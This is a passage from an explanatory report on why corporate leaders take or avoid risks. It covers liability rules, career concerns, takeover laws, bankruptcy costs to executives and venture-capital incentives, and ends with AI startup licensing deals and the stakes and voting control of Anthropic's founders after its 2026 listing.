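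Much of the extra investment seems to have been worthwhile. It was concentrated in companies with good opportunities, and profits rose most at the companies that increased investment most. The old rule had apparently led managers to pass up profitable projects. The effects were larger in family firms and in firms where the chief executive owned more of the company. Leaders of these firms stood to lose both their wealth and their control.

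The two cases are compatible if the leaders had different attitudes to risk to begin with. Without personal liability, a New England bank president had reason to take too much risk with depositors' money. The head of a Korean family company was already cautious, with a fortune tied up in the business, and the threat of dismissal added to that caution. Schoenherr and Starmans (2022) support this reading in *When Should Bankruptcy Law Be Creditor- or Debtor-Friendly?* They found that letting managers stay encourages borrowing and investment where owners and managers would personally lose a lot in bankruptcy. Where they would lose little, stricter treatment encourages both, because lenders' greater willingness to lend matters more than managers' fear. Schoenherr has cautioned that the balance might be different in a country like the UK, where more companies have widely spread ownership.

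Another weakness of dismissal as a penalty is that it doesn't grow with the damage. Schoenherr notes that some theorists expect managers of struggling companies to gamble more when they have more to lose from bankruptcy. Take the company worth $50 million, with $60 million of debt due tomorrow and a 10% chance of saving itself through a ruinous gamble. A manager who will lose their job in any bankruptcy has a strong reason to try it. Under double liability, a manager with 1% of the shares would owe $100,000 if the company stopped now and $400,000 if the gamble failed. That manager would lose more on average by gambling, and so has a reason to stop while creditors can still recover something.

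Even under double liability, leaders can't pay more than they own. A leader with $10 million can lose at most $10 million, whether the company's failure costs other people $100 million or $100 billion. Raising the penalty beyond what leaders can pay doesn't make them more cautious.

Heavy liability might also drive good people away from the job or make them demand more pay. The UK regulators expected shorter deferral to help banks attract and keep staff, but they based this on argument and on what banks told them, not on a measured shortage. Hsu and Lin's *Personal Bankruptcy Laws and Corporate Policies* offers indirect evidence about employees. After a reform made it harder for individuals to escape their debts through bankruptcy, labor costs rose at the companies most affected, which also invested less and took fewer risks. In New England, by contrast, protected and unprotected bank presidents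 reported broadly similar household wealth, so lighter liability doesn't seem to have brought a very different group of people into banking.

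## Do reputation and the wish for a legacy make leaders bolder or more cautious?

When a company fails, its leaders can lose their reputations as well as their money. Leaders know that employers, investors and the business press judge them partly by results. Economists call the effect of these future judgments on present decisions "career concerns". The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard theory in a paper published in 1982 and again in 1999. According to *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, an example in that paper was the first to show that people who worry about their careers may invest too little.

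### What a failure tells the next employer

Suppose half of all managers are able and half are weak, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. A risky project succeeds 80% of the time under an able manager and 20% of the time under a weak one. A sensible employer will then put the chance that a manager is able at 80% if the project succeeds and 20% if it fails. A manager who leaves the company as it is reveals nothing, so the estimate stays at 50%.

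The project succeeds half the time, so the average estimate after it is still 50%. Taking the risk can't improve the manager's reputation on average and makes it more uncertain. If future pay is $10,000 for each percentage point, the manager can choose between a sure $500,000 and an even chance of $800,000 or $200,000. With logarithmic utility and no other wealth, the gamble is worth the same to the manager as a sure $400,000, so the manager turns the project down, even if the owners would have made a large profit from it.

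Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism, Project Choice, and Debt*, showed that managers who are building a reputation favor relatively safe projects, which brings their interests closer to those of lenders even though shareholders hire and fire them. Shareholders of the $100 million company with heavy debt favor gamble A (an even chance of $180 million or nothing), but a manager who fears a visible failure may refuse it. Lenders who expect that refusal can charge less interest, so shareholders can gain from the manager's caution too. At a company without debt, the same caution costs shareholders money when it leads the manager to refuse gamble B.

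Managers also care about when a failure becomes visible. Hirshleifer (1993) argues in *Managerial Reputation and Corporate Investment Decisions* that they have reason to bring good news forward and put bad news off. A manager who avoids any project that might fail next year could still accept a danger that would take ten years to appear, by which time someone else will be in charge.

### When the fear of failure turns into a reason to gamble

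Career concerns can make a manager cautious or bold, depending on how employers reward reputation. Suppose a board keeps a manager only if it sees at least a 40% chance that the manager is able. If the board's estimate is 50%, the manager can keep the job by doing nothing, but would lose it half the time by taking on a risky project. If a bad year has lowered the estimate to 30%, doing nothing means dismissal. The project now has only a 38% chance of success, but success would raise the estimate to 63%, so a manager who wants to stay should take it.

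A contest in which only first place counts has a similar effect. Suppose a rival company is worth $150 million, and the head of the $100 million company cares only about running the larger of the two. Gamble A gives them an even chance of overtaking the rival, and they have no chance if they play it safe. The rival's leader is already ahead, so they have less reason to gamble unless they expect someone to overtake them.

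Employers can create the same incentive by accident. Holmström and Ricart i Costa (1986) modeled a company that protects a risk-averse manager against an unlucky start. The manager's wage then works like an option on their reputation, because it rises if they turn out to be talented, but the company limits the fall if they don't. The manager therefore wants to invest too much, so the company does better to ration the money they can spend.

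Leaders can also take risks to appear skilled. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* describes a surgeon choosing between a drug with well-known effects and an operation that depends on the surgeon's skill. If confident surgeons usually operate, patients may suspect that a surgeon who prefers the drug lacks confidence. A less skilled surgeon then has a reason to operate even when the drug would be better for the patient.

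Failure hurts a manager's reputation less when rivals fail too. If one company's project collapses while its rivals' projects succeed, employers will suspect the manager. If the whole industry tried the same thing and it worked for nobody, they will probably blame the technology or the market. Hirshleifer describes a related tendency for managers to copy what the best managers are seen to do. A leader who does what rivals are doing risks little blame, while one who stays out may look foolish if they succeed. An industry-wide failure is also likely to do more harm to outsiders, so concern for reputation restrains leaders least when outsiders most need that restraint.

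### What managers did when takeovers became harder

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed "business combination" laws. If a buyer acquired a large stake in a company without its board's approval, these laws blocked mergers and certain other deals between the two for three to five years. Hostile buyers often planned to sell part of the company to pay for the takeover, so the laws made takeovers harder to finance and gave managers more freedom to do as they liked.

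Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws to find out what managers wanted. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so Delaware's 1988 law let them compare a New York plant owned by a Delaware company with one owned by a California company. Their data covered American manufacturing from 1976 to 1995.

The protected companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. Both rates fell by about two percentage points, from yearly averages of about 9% for closures and nearly 7% for openings. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers, while productivity and profitability fell. The companies didn't grow overall. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the typical manager cared more about avoiding difficult decisions than about building an empire. Avoiding difficult decisions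 can differ from avoiding risk, because a company that keeps its worst plants open may be more likely to fail eventually.

Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, found that managers also worked to make their companies safer. In their 2014 draft, the volatility of protected companies' shares fell by about 5% and their cash holdings rose by 13%. These companies also made 27% more acquisitions, and two-thirds of the additional deals were in industries new to them. Their shares fell by an average of 1.2% around the acquisition announcements.

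The increase in acquisitions that spread a company across industries was concentrated among managers with the most to lose. It appeared only at companies with above-median debt, and only where insiders owned more than the median share. It was strongest among chief executives under 55, who had the most career ahead of them. Those who bought more companies were also less likely to lose their jobs over the next ten years.

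Managers took fewer risks when their jobs became safer because the laws reduced the danger of being too cautious but not the danger of bankruptcy. Before the laws, an overly cautious manager could expect to attract a hostile buyer.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found no increase in diversification, but Gormley and Matsa argue that earlier researchers missed the rise in acquisitions because of errors in their statistical methods, such as controlling for variables that the laws could affect.

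Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, doubt that the laws make a good experiment. They point out that 38 states had already given companies strong protection under earlier laws, which the Supreme Court effectively struck down in 1982. Some companies had also lobbied for the new laws. When they repeated earlier tests on seven outcomes and allowed for these complications, the business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of them. Gormley and Matsa report that their results hold when they leave out the companies that lobbied and account for other legal changes.

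Researchers have also used these laws so often that some results are probably due to chance. Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Reusing Natural Experiments*, counted 114 tested outcomes, 73 of them with statistically significant results. Only 28, including plant openings and closings, stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. None of the results for takeovers themselves was significant, even without the correction. Managers may have responded to a change in the threat of takeover that didn't show up in the number of deals, but these results still cast some doubt on the theory that the laws worked by making takeovers less likely.

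Competition seems to limit how cautious managers can be. Giroud and Mueller, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that anti-takeover laws hurt companies' operating performance only in industries with little competition. There is therefore stronger evidence of caution among comfortable managers with something to protect than among leaders in close competition with rivals.

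### What bankruptcy costs a chief executive

Managers' fear of bankruptcy seems reasonable. In *How Costly is Corporate Bankruptcy for the CEO?*, Eckbo, Thorburn and Wang (2016) studied 322 large listed American companies that filed between 1996 and 2007 for Chapter 11, the court process for reorganizing a bankrupt company. Of the people who had been chief executive three years before the filing, 86% had left the job by the end of the year after the company came out of bankruptcy.

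About a third of the 322 kept their position or found another executive job, typically with no change in pay. The other two-thirds left executive work. Their median loss of pay up to age 65 was worth $7.2 million, or 4.6 times their old yearly pay. This is an upper limit, because some would have retired anyway.

Many also lost money on their shares. Among those who stayed until the year of the filing, the median value of their shares fell from $11 million three years before the bankruptcy to $2 million one year before. Their stake stayed at about 3% of the company, which suggests that most didn't sell as the danger grew.

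These figures give a rough estimate of how much career concerns add to an executive's caution. A two-in-three chance of losing $7.2 million costs $4.8 million on average. Suppose an executive with $11 million of ordinary shares considers a gamble with an even chance of wiping out the company. Diversified shareholders would accept if success at least doubled the company's value. The executive stands to lose $15.8 million, counting both the shares and the average career loss, so even without risk aversion they would want success to multiply the company's value by about 2.4. But if they held options that would bring $20 million after success and were worth nothing otherwise, the career loss alone wouldn't stop them.

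*Control Benefits and CEO Discipline in Automatic Bankruptcy Auctions*, by Eckbo and Thorburn, argues that concern for reputation and the value executives place on being in control restrain them from gambling with lenders' money when their company is in severe trouble. The paper studies Sweden, where bankruptcy automatically ended a chief executive's employment and sent the company to auction, and finds that the median chief executive lost 40% of their income. Concern for reputation can restrain executives only if future employers judge an orderly bankruptcy less harshly than a reckless collapse, since otherwise caution would not protect their reputation.

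It's also unclear how much of the loss is a punishment for failure. In a summary of their Norwegian research for the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2022), Grindaker, Kostøl and Roszbach list three possible causes. Bankrupt companies may have had less skilled chief executives, the executives' skills may have been useful mainly at that company, or other employers may attach a stigma to bankruptcy. If the first explanation is right, some of these executives would have earned less later even without the bankruptcy, so the raw figures exaggerate the penalty for taking a risk.

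### Leaders who misjudge the odds

A leader may take a bad gamble because they would profit from it, or because they think it's a good one. Rasmusen (1992) makes a similar distinction about caution, which can come from mistakes as well as incentives.

Suppose a leader owns 1% of the $100 million company in ordinary shares and cares only about the average result. They believe gamble A has a 60% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%. They expect the gamble to make the company worth $108 million on average, so they accept it, believing they are serving the owners. Giving them more shares would only increase the profit they expect. An independent forecast or a board that can refuse the gamble might help.

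The leader with options exercisable at $100 million accepts gamble A while knowing the true odds, so they would learn nothing new from a better forecast. To deter them, the board would have to change how it pays them. Large penalties could restrain either leader, but they work less well on an overconfident one, who thinks a penalty is unlikely.

Malmendier and Tate studied overconfidence in *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008). One sign they used was a chief executive keeping valuable options that someone with so much wealth in one company would normally have exercised. Overconfident chief executives had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition. When they announced one, their company's shares fell by an average of 0.9%, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives. Executives might also keep options because they like risk or know something good about the company, so the measure is imperfect.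 But an executive who merely likes risk has no obvious reason to overpay for another company.

Fame might worsen overconfidence. In *Superstar CEOs* (2008), Malmendier and Tate compared chief executives who won awards from national business publications with similar ones who didn't. The winners' companies went on to do worse in both stock returns and accounting results. Another version of the study reports that this underperformance went beyond the usual tendency for exceptional results to fade. In a 2009 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Malmendier and Tate add that the winners' pay rose and that they spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. They were also more likely to manipulate reported earnings. The effects were strongest at poorly governed companies.

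None of this shows that the winners took bigger risks. Distraction could explain the poor results, and a celebrity who manipulates the accounts may be trying to hide disappointing results. The awards may not have caused these outcomes, either. Malmendier told MIT Sloan Management Review that the publications might be good at picking people who are about to underperform. A charismatic leader might also attract awards and have more volatile results for reasons unrelated to the awards.

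Founders are another group with a reputation for boldness. The finance researcher Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found in 2009 that large American companies led by their founders spent more on research and equipment than other large companies. Founders ran about 11% of the companies in that study, but Eckbo and colleagues found that founders ran 18% of the large companies that later went bankrupt. The two samples differ in other ways, so this is only a hint that founders run greater risks. Founders at the bankrupt companies owned an average of 14% of the shares, compared with 5% for other chief executives. Large holdings should make risk-averse people more careful, so if founders are bolder, the reason is probably not the size of their stake. Founders may be overconfident, but they may also lead younger companies with more opportunities to invest.

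### The wish to be remembered

Some leaders want to be remembered for a great achievement long after they have stopped caring about their next job. This could make them bolder if people remember triumphs and forget failures. It could also make them more careful, because a leader who hopes to pass on a company that lasts for a century has a strong reason not to gamble with its survival. People also remember some failures, and Richard Fuld is now known mainly for the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

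Behavior near retirement offers a partial test, because an executive who is about to leave has little career left to protect but still has a legacy. Gormley and Matsa's finding that younger chief executives were the most cautious fits the idea that caution fades as retirement approaches, but weaker career concerns alone would explain that. Dechow and Sloan found in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem* (1991) that chief executives tended to spend less on research in their final years, whereas someone who wanted to be remembered for a breakthrough would be more likely to increase it. The cuts could have raised profits just before the executive left, though they might also reflect poor results at companies that were about to change leaders.

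These studies measure age and spending, not what the executives hoped to be remembered for. The claim that leaders gamble with their companies for the sake of a legacy therefore rests mostly on anecdote, including what some AI company leaders have said about power and leaving a mark. Such remarks can reflect what a person values, but people also talk this way to attract staff and investors. To learn whether the wish for a legacy changes decisions, researchers would need to compare leaders who want one with leaders who don't but who have similar pay, prospects and beliefs about the odds.

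## Why would startup founders bet the company when most of their wealth is in it?

A founder usually has more to lose from a failed gamble than a hired executive does. Suppose a founder has logarithmic utility, owns $20 million of shares in a debt-free startup and has $1 million elsewhere. If a gamble had a 50% chance of wiping out the startup, the founder would want success to multiply the company's value by at least 22 before accepting, while diversified shareholders would want it to at least double.

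Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, calculated how much this kind of risk reduces the value of founding a company. They studied American startups backed by venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies. The founders accepted below-market salaries in return for shares that paid out when the company went public or was bought. The average payout was $5.8 million, but almost three-quarters of the founders received nothing and a few received over $1 billion. Compared with a safe salaried job, the chance to found such a company was worth only slightly more than zero to someone with a risk aversion of two.

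Some people start companies despite the risk because they are unusually bold or optimistic, or because they enjoy being in charge. They also have little money at stake on the first day. It is harder to explain why a founder whose shares are now worth $20 million would keep risking them. Investors may be part of the reason.

### Investors who need a huge success

A venture fund that puts equal amounts into 20 startups triples its money if 19 fail and one grows to 60 times its original value. If all 20 grow by half, the fund makes only 50%. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that this arithmetic leads investors to push founders towards more risk than the founders would choose themselves.

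They cite figures that Chris Dixon, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, published from the records of one large investor in venture funds. About 6% of the investments produced about 60% of the returns, and the most successful funds had more losing investments than other funds. Fund managers typically keep 20% of a fund's profits without sharing its losses, so their pay is convex. Most of the money comes from pension funds, universities and other institutions that hold many other assets and can easily bear the failure of one startup.

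### How the investors' shares change the founder's choice

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock with a liquidation preference, which gives them the right to be repaid before founders and staff when someone buys the startup. If investors have put in $20 million and the startup sells for $20 million, the founder gets nothing.

Broughman and Wansley use the example of a hypothetical startup to show how this affects a founder's choices. The startup needs $10 million now and $10 million later. Once it has the first $10 million, the founder chooses a cautious or a risky plan. The startup then has an even chance of a good or a poor start, followed by an even chance of a good or a poor finish.

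| What the startup is worth | Cautious plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Poor start, poor finish | $12m | $0 |
| Poor start, good finish | $25m | $50m |
| Good start, poor finish | $20m | $0 |
| Good start, good finish | $75m | $150m |
| Average | $33m | $50m |

The founder has no other wealth, and their utility is the square root of their wealth, which makes them somewhat less risk-averse than someone with logarithmic utility. Investors compete for the deal, so they accept a stake worth exactly what they pay.

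If the investors buy ordinary shares, the founder chooses the cautious plan. The investors expect this and ask for 43.5% of the company for the first $10 million. The shares the founder has left after both rounds are worth as much to the founder as a sure $10.7 million under the cautious plan and a sure $10.1 million under the risky plan.

If the investors buy preferred stock, they take the first $20 million of any sale and then a share of the rest. The founder now gets nothing after a poor finish under either plan. After a good finish, the founder gets $4.3 million or $47.1 million under the cautious plan, depending on the start, and $17.1 million or $102.9 million under the risky one. The founder never gets less under the risky plan, so even an extremely risk-averse founder would choose it. The founder in our example would value the risky plan as much as a certain $12.7 million, and the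 cautious plan as much as a certain $5 million.

The founder's tolerance for risk hasn't changed, but caution no longer protects anything. Broughman and Wansley compare the liquidation preference to the exercise price of an option. The effect depends on the numbers, however. If the cautious plan had left the startup worth at least $40 million even in a bad outcome, the founder would have had something to lose. Many investors hold a different kind of preferred stock, which makes them choose between repayment and an ordinary share of the proceeds. Broughman and Wansley accept that this kind can discourage risk when the likely sale prices are close to the price at which investors would switch from repayment to a share.

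### Cash before the result is known

Preferred stock gives the founder a reason to take risks but also makes the founder's position riskier. In the example, an average payout of $30 million is worth only $12.7 million to the founder, who might turn down the investment or sell the company early to be safe.

Broughman and Wansley think investors solve this problem with an unwritten bargain. If the founder pursues a risky strategy, the investors will let them sell some shares early, keep them in charge when the company struggles and help them find a soft landing if it fails. These promises would be hard to write into a contract, so investors build a reputation for being "founder-friendly".

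The alternative is an investor who monitors the founder and can replace them. In the example, monitoring makes the startup worth 10% more after a poor start. But the founder then loses the enjoyment of running the company their own way, which they value at $2 million. Half of all starts are poor, so this loss averages $1 million.

The founder-friendly investor can also offer a secondary sale, in which the founder sells existing shares to a new holder. After a good start, the investor pays a fair price of $2 million for shares that would have brought the founder $4 million after a good finish and nothing after a poor one, so the founder's average payout doesn't change.

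| Investor, with preferred stock and the risky plan | Founder's average payout | Equivalent sure sum | Enjoyment of being in charge | Total value to founder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors the founder | $31.25m | $13.7m | $1m | $14.7m |
| Founder-friendly | $30m | $12.7m | $2m | $14.7m |
| Founder-friendly, with $2m sale | $30m | $15.2m | $2m | $17.2m |

Without the sale, the two investors' offers are almost equally attractive. The sale adds about $2.5 million of value for the founder, although it involves only $2 million and happens half the time. The effect is this large because the founder would otherwise have nothing after a good start followed by a poor finish. If the founder had $1 million elsewhere, the sale would add about $1.3 million.

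The comparison favors the founder-friendly investor because only that investor offers the sale. If the monitoring investor made the same offer, its deal would be worth about $17.3 million to the founder, slightly more than the founder-friendly investor's. Broughman and Wansley explain that a monitoring investor might refuse because founders who have cashed out may work less hard, and those who know their company is overvalued will be the most eager to sell. But the example supports early cash more strongly than it supports leaving founders unsupervised.

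Selling shares early can also change which plan the founder chooses, even without a liquidation preference. When the investors held ordinary shares, the founder slightly preferred the cautious plan. If the founder expects to be able to sell $2 million of shares after a good start, the value of the risky plan rises to $12.2 million and the value of the cautious plan to $10.8 million, so the founder switches. A founder with logarithmic utility and $1 million elsewhere would stay cautious, but would switch if the investor promised to buy $10 million of shares only under the risky plan. Broughman and Wansley suggest that investors can set such a condition informally, because they can see which strategy the founder has followed before they agree to a sale.

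Some founders sell shares early. Broughman and Wansley quote a Silicon Valley lawyer who said in 2021 that founders received some cash in half of startups' first and second major funding rounds. Adam Neumann, co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, took out at least $700 million through share sales and loans before the company abandoned its plan to go public in 2019. That made him rich whatever happened to WeWork, but it doesn't show that the prospect of cash led him to expand the company so fast.

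### Investors who hold founders back

An older theory holds that investors need to supervise founders, who know more about their startup and may waste money or pursue projects for their own enjoyment. Investors therefore pay in stages, usually enough for 12 to 24 months at a time, and take seats on the board. William Sahlman and Ronald Gilson, who helped develop this theory, saw that option-like shares could tempt founders to take too much risk, but they expected close supervision to prevent it.

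Broughman and Wansley cite several studies that support the older view. In a 1989 survey, venture investors reported spending about half their time monitoring their companies. Hellmann and Puri found in 2002 that startups were more than twice as likely to change their chief executive if they had raised venture capital. Ewens and Marx found in 2018 that replacing founders improved startups' performance. These studies are good evidence that investors intervene and that intervening can help, but they don't establish that investors make startups safer, because a new chief executive may pursue growth more aggressively than the founder did.

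Investors also seem to intervene less than they used to. A study from the mid-1990s found that 40% of founders who were chief executives lost that job within 40 months. Among startups that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced the founder with an outsider within four years. The share of boards that investors controlled after the first major funding round fell from 37% in 2002 to 10% in 2017.

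One explanation for why investors supervise founders so little is competition, since a founder with several offers can refuse supervision. Another is cheap cloud computing, which lets funds place many small bets and give each little attention. But if supervision makes startups more valuable, investors who supervise should be able to win deals by paying more. Broughman and Wansley reply that a higher price leaves the founder with more shares, and so with more risk. In their example, the supervising investor's deal brings the founder $1.25 million more on average, but because of the added risk the founder values the increase at just under $1 million, slightly less than the enjoyment they lose by being supervised.

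The evidence that investors push founders into risks comes mostly from individual cases. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, recalled planning to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. An investor on the board told him the target should be five times higher. Regulators later investigated the company because some of its salespeople weren't licensed to sell insurance. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge they can't observe most of investors' private advice or the safer strategies a startup rejected.

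Court records show that Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices, was running out of cash in March 2015 when it received an offer of $825 million. Its board, which expected the company to be worth at least $1 billion after going public, dismissed the offer. One director, whose fund held ordinary as well as preferred shares, later urged a quick sale. Another, from a venture firm, said he wouldn't accept less than $1.5 billion. The chief executive, whose options would pay out only at a high price, agreed with him. The company never went public and sold itself that September for $425 million, of which the ordinary shareholders received about $40 million.

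Some of them sued, and Vice Chancellor Laster found enough evidence for a trial on whether the directors' own interests had made them seek too much risk. The parties settled for $52 million, so no court decided the question. The directors may simply have misjudged the market, but the board split as one would expect if preferred stock and options encouraged directors to hold out.

### What a soft landing does to the odds

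One common soft landing for founders of a failing startup is an acqui-hire. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Risk-Seeking Corporate Governance* defines this as the purchase of a startup mainly to hire its employees, with no plan to continue the business. The founders get jobs and can present the sale as a success, even if the investors lose their money.

The founder with $20 million of shares and $1 million elsewhere illustrates how a soft landing differs from early cash. The table shows how large a success the founder would need to accept a 50% chance of ruin, ignoring any liquidation preference.

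| The founder's protection | Success must multiply the company's value by |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Sells $5m of shares beforehand | 4.5 |
| Sells $10m of shares beforehand | 2.9 |
| Receives $5m only if the company fails | 3.6 |
| Receives $10m only if the company fails | 1.95 |

Early cash is a form of outside wealth, so it brings the founder's willingness to take risks closer to that of diversified shareholders, but never above theirs. A payment that depends on the company failing can raise it above theirs. Once that payment exceeds about $9.8 million, this founder will accept some gambles that lose money on average.

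### AI founders who moved to a larger company

Several AI startups have made deals in which their founders took jobs at a much larger company while the startup continued to exist. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025) calls these "reverse acquihires". The larger company hires the people it wants and pays to license the startup's technology, which helps it avoid the antitrust review that a purchase might bring.

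Microsoft made an early deal of this kind in 2024 with Inflection, a chatbot company. Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million and hired most of the staff, including Mustafa Suleyman and his co-founders, while Inflection stayed independent. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*, citing a Reuters source, reports that Inflection used the license fee to pay some investors 1.5 times what they had put in.

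Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, a chatbot company whose founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had previously worked at Google. The two returned to Google with some of their researchers, while most of the staff stayed to run the chatbot business. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion and that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars.

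The remaining staff fared worse at Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool. After a planned sale to OpenAI fell through in July 2025, Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion for a license and to hire the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of researchers. Most of the roughly 250 employees stayed at Windsurf. Days later another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. Within weeks it had laid off about 30 of them and offered the others money to leave.

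The chip designer Groq made a much larger deal with Nvidia in December 2025. Its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia, and a Groq investor put the price at $20 billion. The Decoder reported that employees who moved, including those who had worked at Groq for less than a year, would receive cash for shares they fully owned and Nvidia stock for the rest. Shareholders were to receive about 85% of their money at once and the rest during 2026. Groq continued under a new chief executive. By August 2026, investors valued it at $3.5 billion, half its valuation before the deal (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*).

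That August, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a license from Poolside, which builds AI models for programming. It also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invested another $1 billion in the company. The three founders stayed, and Poolside planned to pass the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. How much the founders gain depends on how much of that money goes to their own shares. Vested Finance reports that the deal came soon after Poolside missed a deadline to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 AI chips and lost the cluster, so investors were offered a large payout despite a serious setback.

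More such deals may follow. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) describes early discussions that could end with Nvidia hiring Reflection AI's staff and taking its technology. Regulators have examined some of these arrangements but had not undone any as of December 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Nvidia seals tech licensing deal with AI startup Groq, hires key execs*.

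These deals show that AI founders can do very well even when their company loses the people who built its technology. They are weaker evidence that founders profit from failure. Groq's price was nearly three times its previous valuation, so its investors' bet had succeeded. The deals also cover only startups that had something a larger company wanted, and founders can't have been sure of such an offer when deciding how much risk to take.

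We also can't tell from the deals why the founders took their earlier risks. Groq had been raising money since 2016, long before the Inflection deal. Founders who started later may well have counted on a similar exit, but nobody has shown that this changed their plans. Researchers could test this by comparing how fast similar startups spent their money before and after 2024, in fields where large companies make these deals and in fields where they don't.

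Some AI founders may feel safe without a deal. A leading researcher could probably get a highly paid job at a large company whether or not their startup failed. Like outside wealth, that option makes failure less frightening without rewarding it.

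## What do the leaders of AI companies stand to gain and lose?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. American law required it to disclose beforehand what its leaders owned and how much control they had. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hasn't listed its shares, so most of the evidence about its leaders comes from a court case and interviews.

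### Anthropic's seven founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, is its president. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, used the company's October filing to estimate that each of the seven owned about 240 million shares, or 1.4% of the company. At $58.90 a share, the price investors had paid that spring, each stake was worth about $14 billion. (Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since the beginning, isn't one of the seven, and the filing doesn't give his stake.)

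The 1.4% figure allows for shares Anthropic has not yet issued, such as those employees can buy with their options. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), about 13.1 billion shares would exist after the offering. Each founder owned about 1.8% of those.

In Anthropic's offering, each founder sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That was about 1.4% of each founder's holding, and the remaining shares were worth about $20 billion at the same price.

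There is little sign that the founders were taking advantage of a price they knew was too high, even though the shares fell 27%, from $111.50 in the first trade on the open market to $81.91 at the close on November 24. Anthropic (2026) announced nine days before the listing how many shares existing holders would sell, and the founders sold exactly that number. The company, by contrast, increased its own part of the sale from 801 million shares to about 956 million, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic七位创始人IPO套现近20亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

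The founders also kept enough shares to lose far more than they had cashed out. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Over the next three trading days they fell to $81.91, which cut the value of each founder's remaining stake by about $3.7 billion. But now that the company is listed, the founders can sell gradually on the public market, as the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman did.

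### How a $20 billion stake affects caution

Options make up less than 1% of the holdings that Lichtenberg counted, although founders may have other options that vest later. The leaders' wealth therefore rises and falls almost in proportion to the share price.

Suppose a founder has logarithmic utility, $20 billion of shares, and no other wealth except the $279 million left from the sale after the underwriters' fee, ignoring tax. This founder would accept a 50% chance of the company being wiped out only if success would multiply its value by at least 74. At these odds, the multiple needed by someone with logarithmic utility is one plus their total wealth divided by the part that is safe. A founder who had sold a tenth of their shares would need a multiple of 11, and one who had sold half would need three, compared with two for diversified shareholders.

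Logarithmic utility may describe billionaires badly, because it implies that going from $10 billion to $20 billion is as satisfying as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Suppose instead that wealth above $200 million makes no difference to the founder. Before the sale, a founder who owned only shares would have refused any serious risk of ruin, because they could lose everything and gain nothing they wanted. After the sale, they have enough cash whatever happens to the company. Their personal finances then give them no reason to protect Anthropic or gamble with it, so their decisions about the company depend on their other goals.

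A sale of 1.4% could therefore change a founder's attitude to risk a lot or hardly at all, depending on how much money they want for themselves and how much they already had elsewhere, neither of which appears in a prospectus.

One of those other goals is charity. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, though the pledge is voluntary and revocable. At $83 a share, 80% of what the seven still own is worth about $110 billion. If the causes a founder wants to support could use far more than this, that founder has reason to value each extra dollar about equally. They would then judge a gamble by its average result, much as a diversified shareholder does, and so might accept risks that someone saving for their family would refuse.

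The pledges could also encourage caution, because they all depend on Anthropic. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes nonprofits that are preparing to expand. If Anthropic failed, those nonprofits would lose the expected money from all seven founders at once.

### Control without ownership

The voting power of Anthropic's seven founders doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a separate company owned by the founders holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. If most of the founders can't agree how to use it, its votes split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for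 90 days.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, limits this control by electing most of the board. The share that gives its trustees this power gives them no financial stake. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the Class F share votes. If all seven founders did this, they would together own about 0.25% of the company but still control the largest block of votes. A fall in the share price would then cost them far less than it would cost other shareholders.

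Control can make founders more careful, because they would lose it if the company collapsed. It also protects them from shareholders who want faster growth. Protection from takeovers seems to have made managers more cautious in the 1980s, but competition seems to limit this effect, and Anthropic has strong rivals. Its founders can ignore impatient shareholders more easily than customers who prefer a rival's model.

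### OpenAI's president and chief executive

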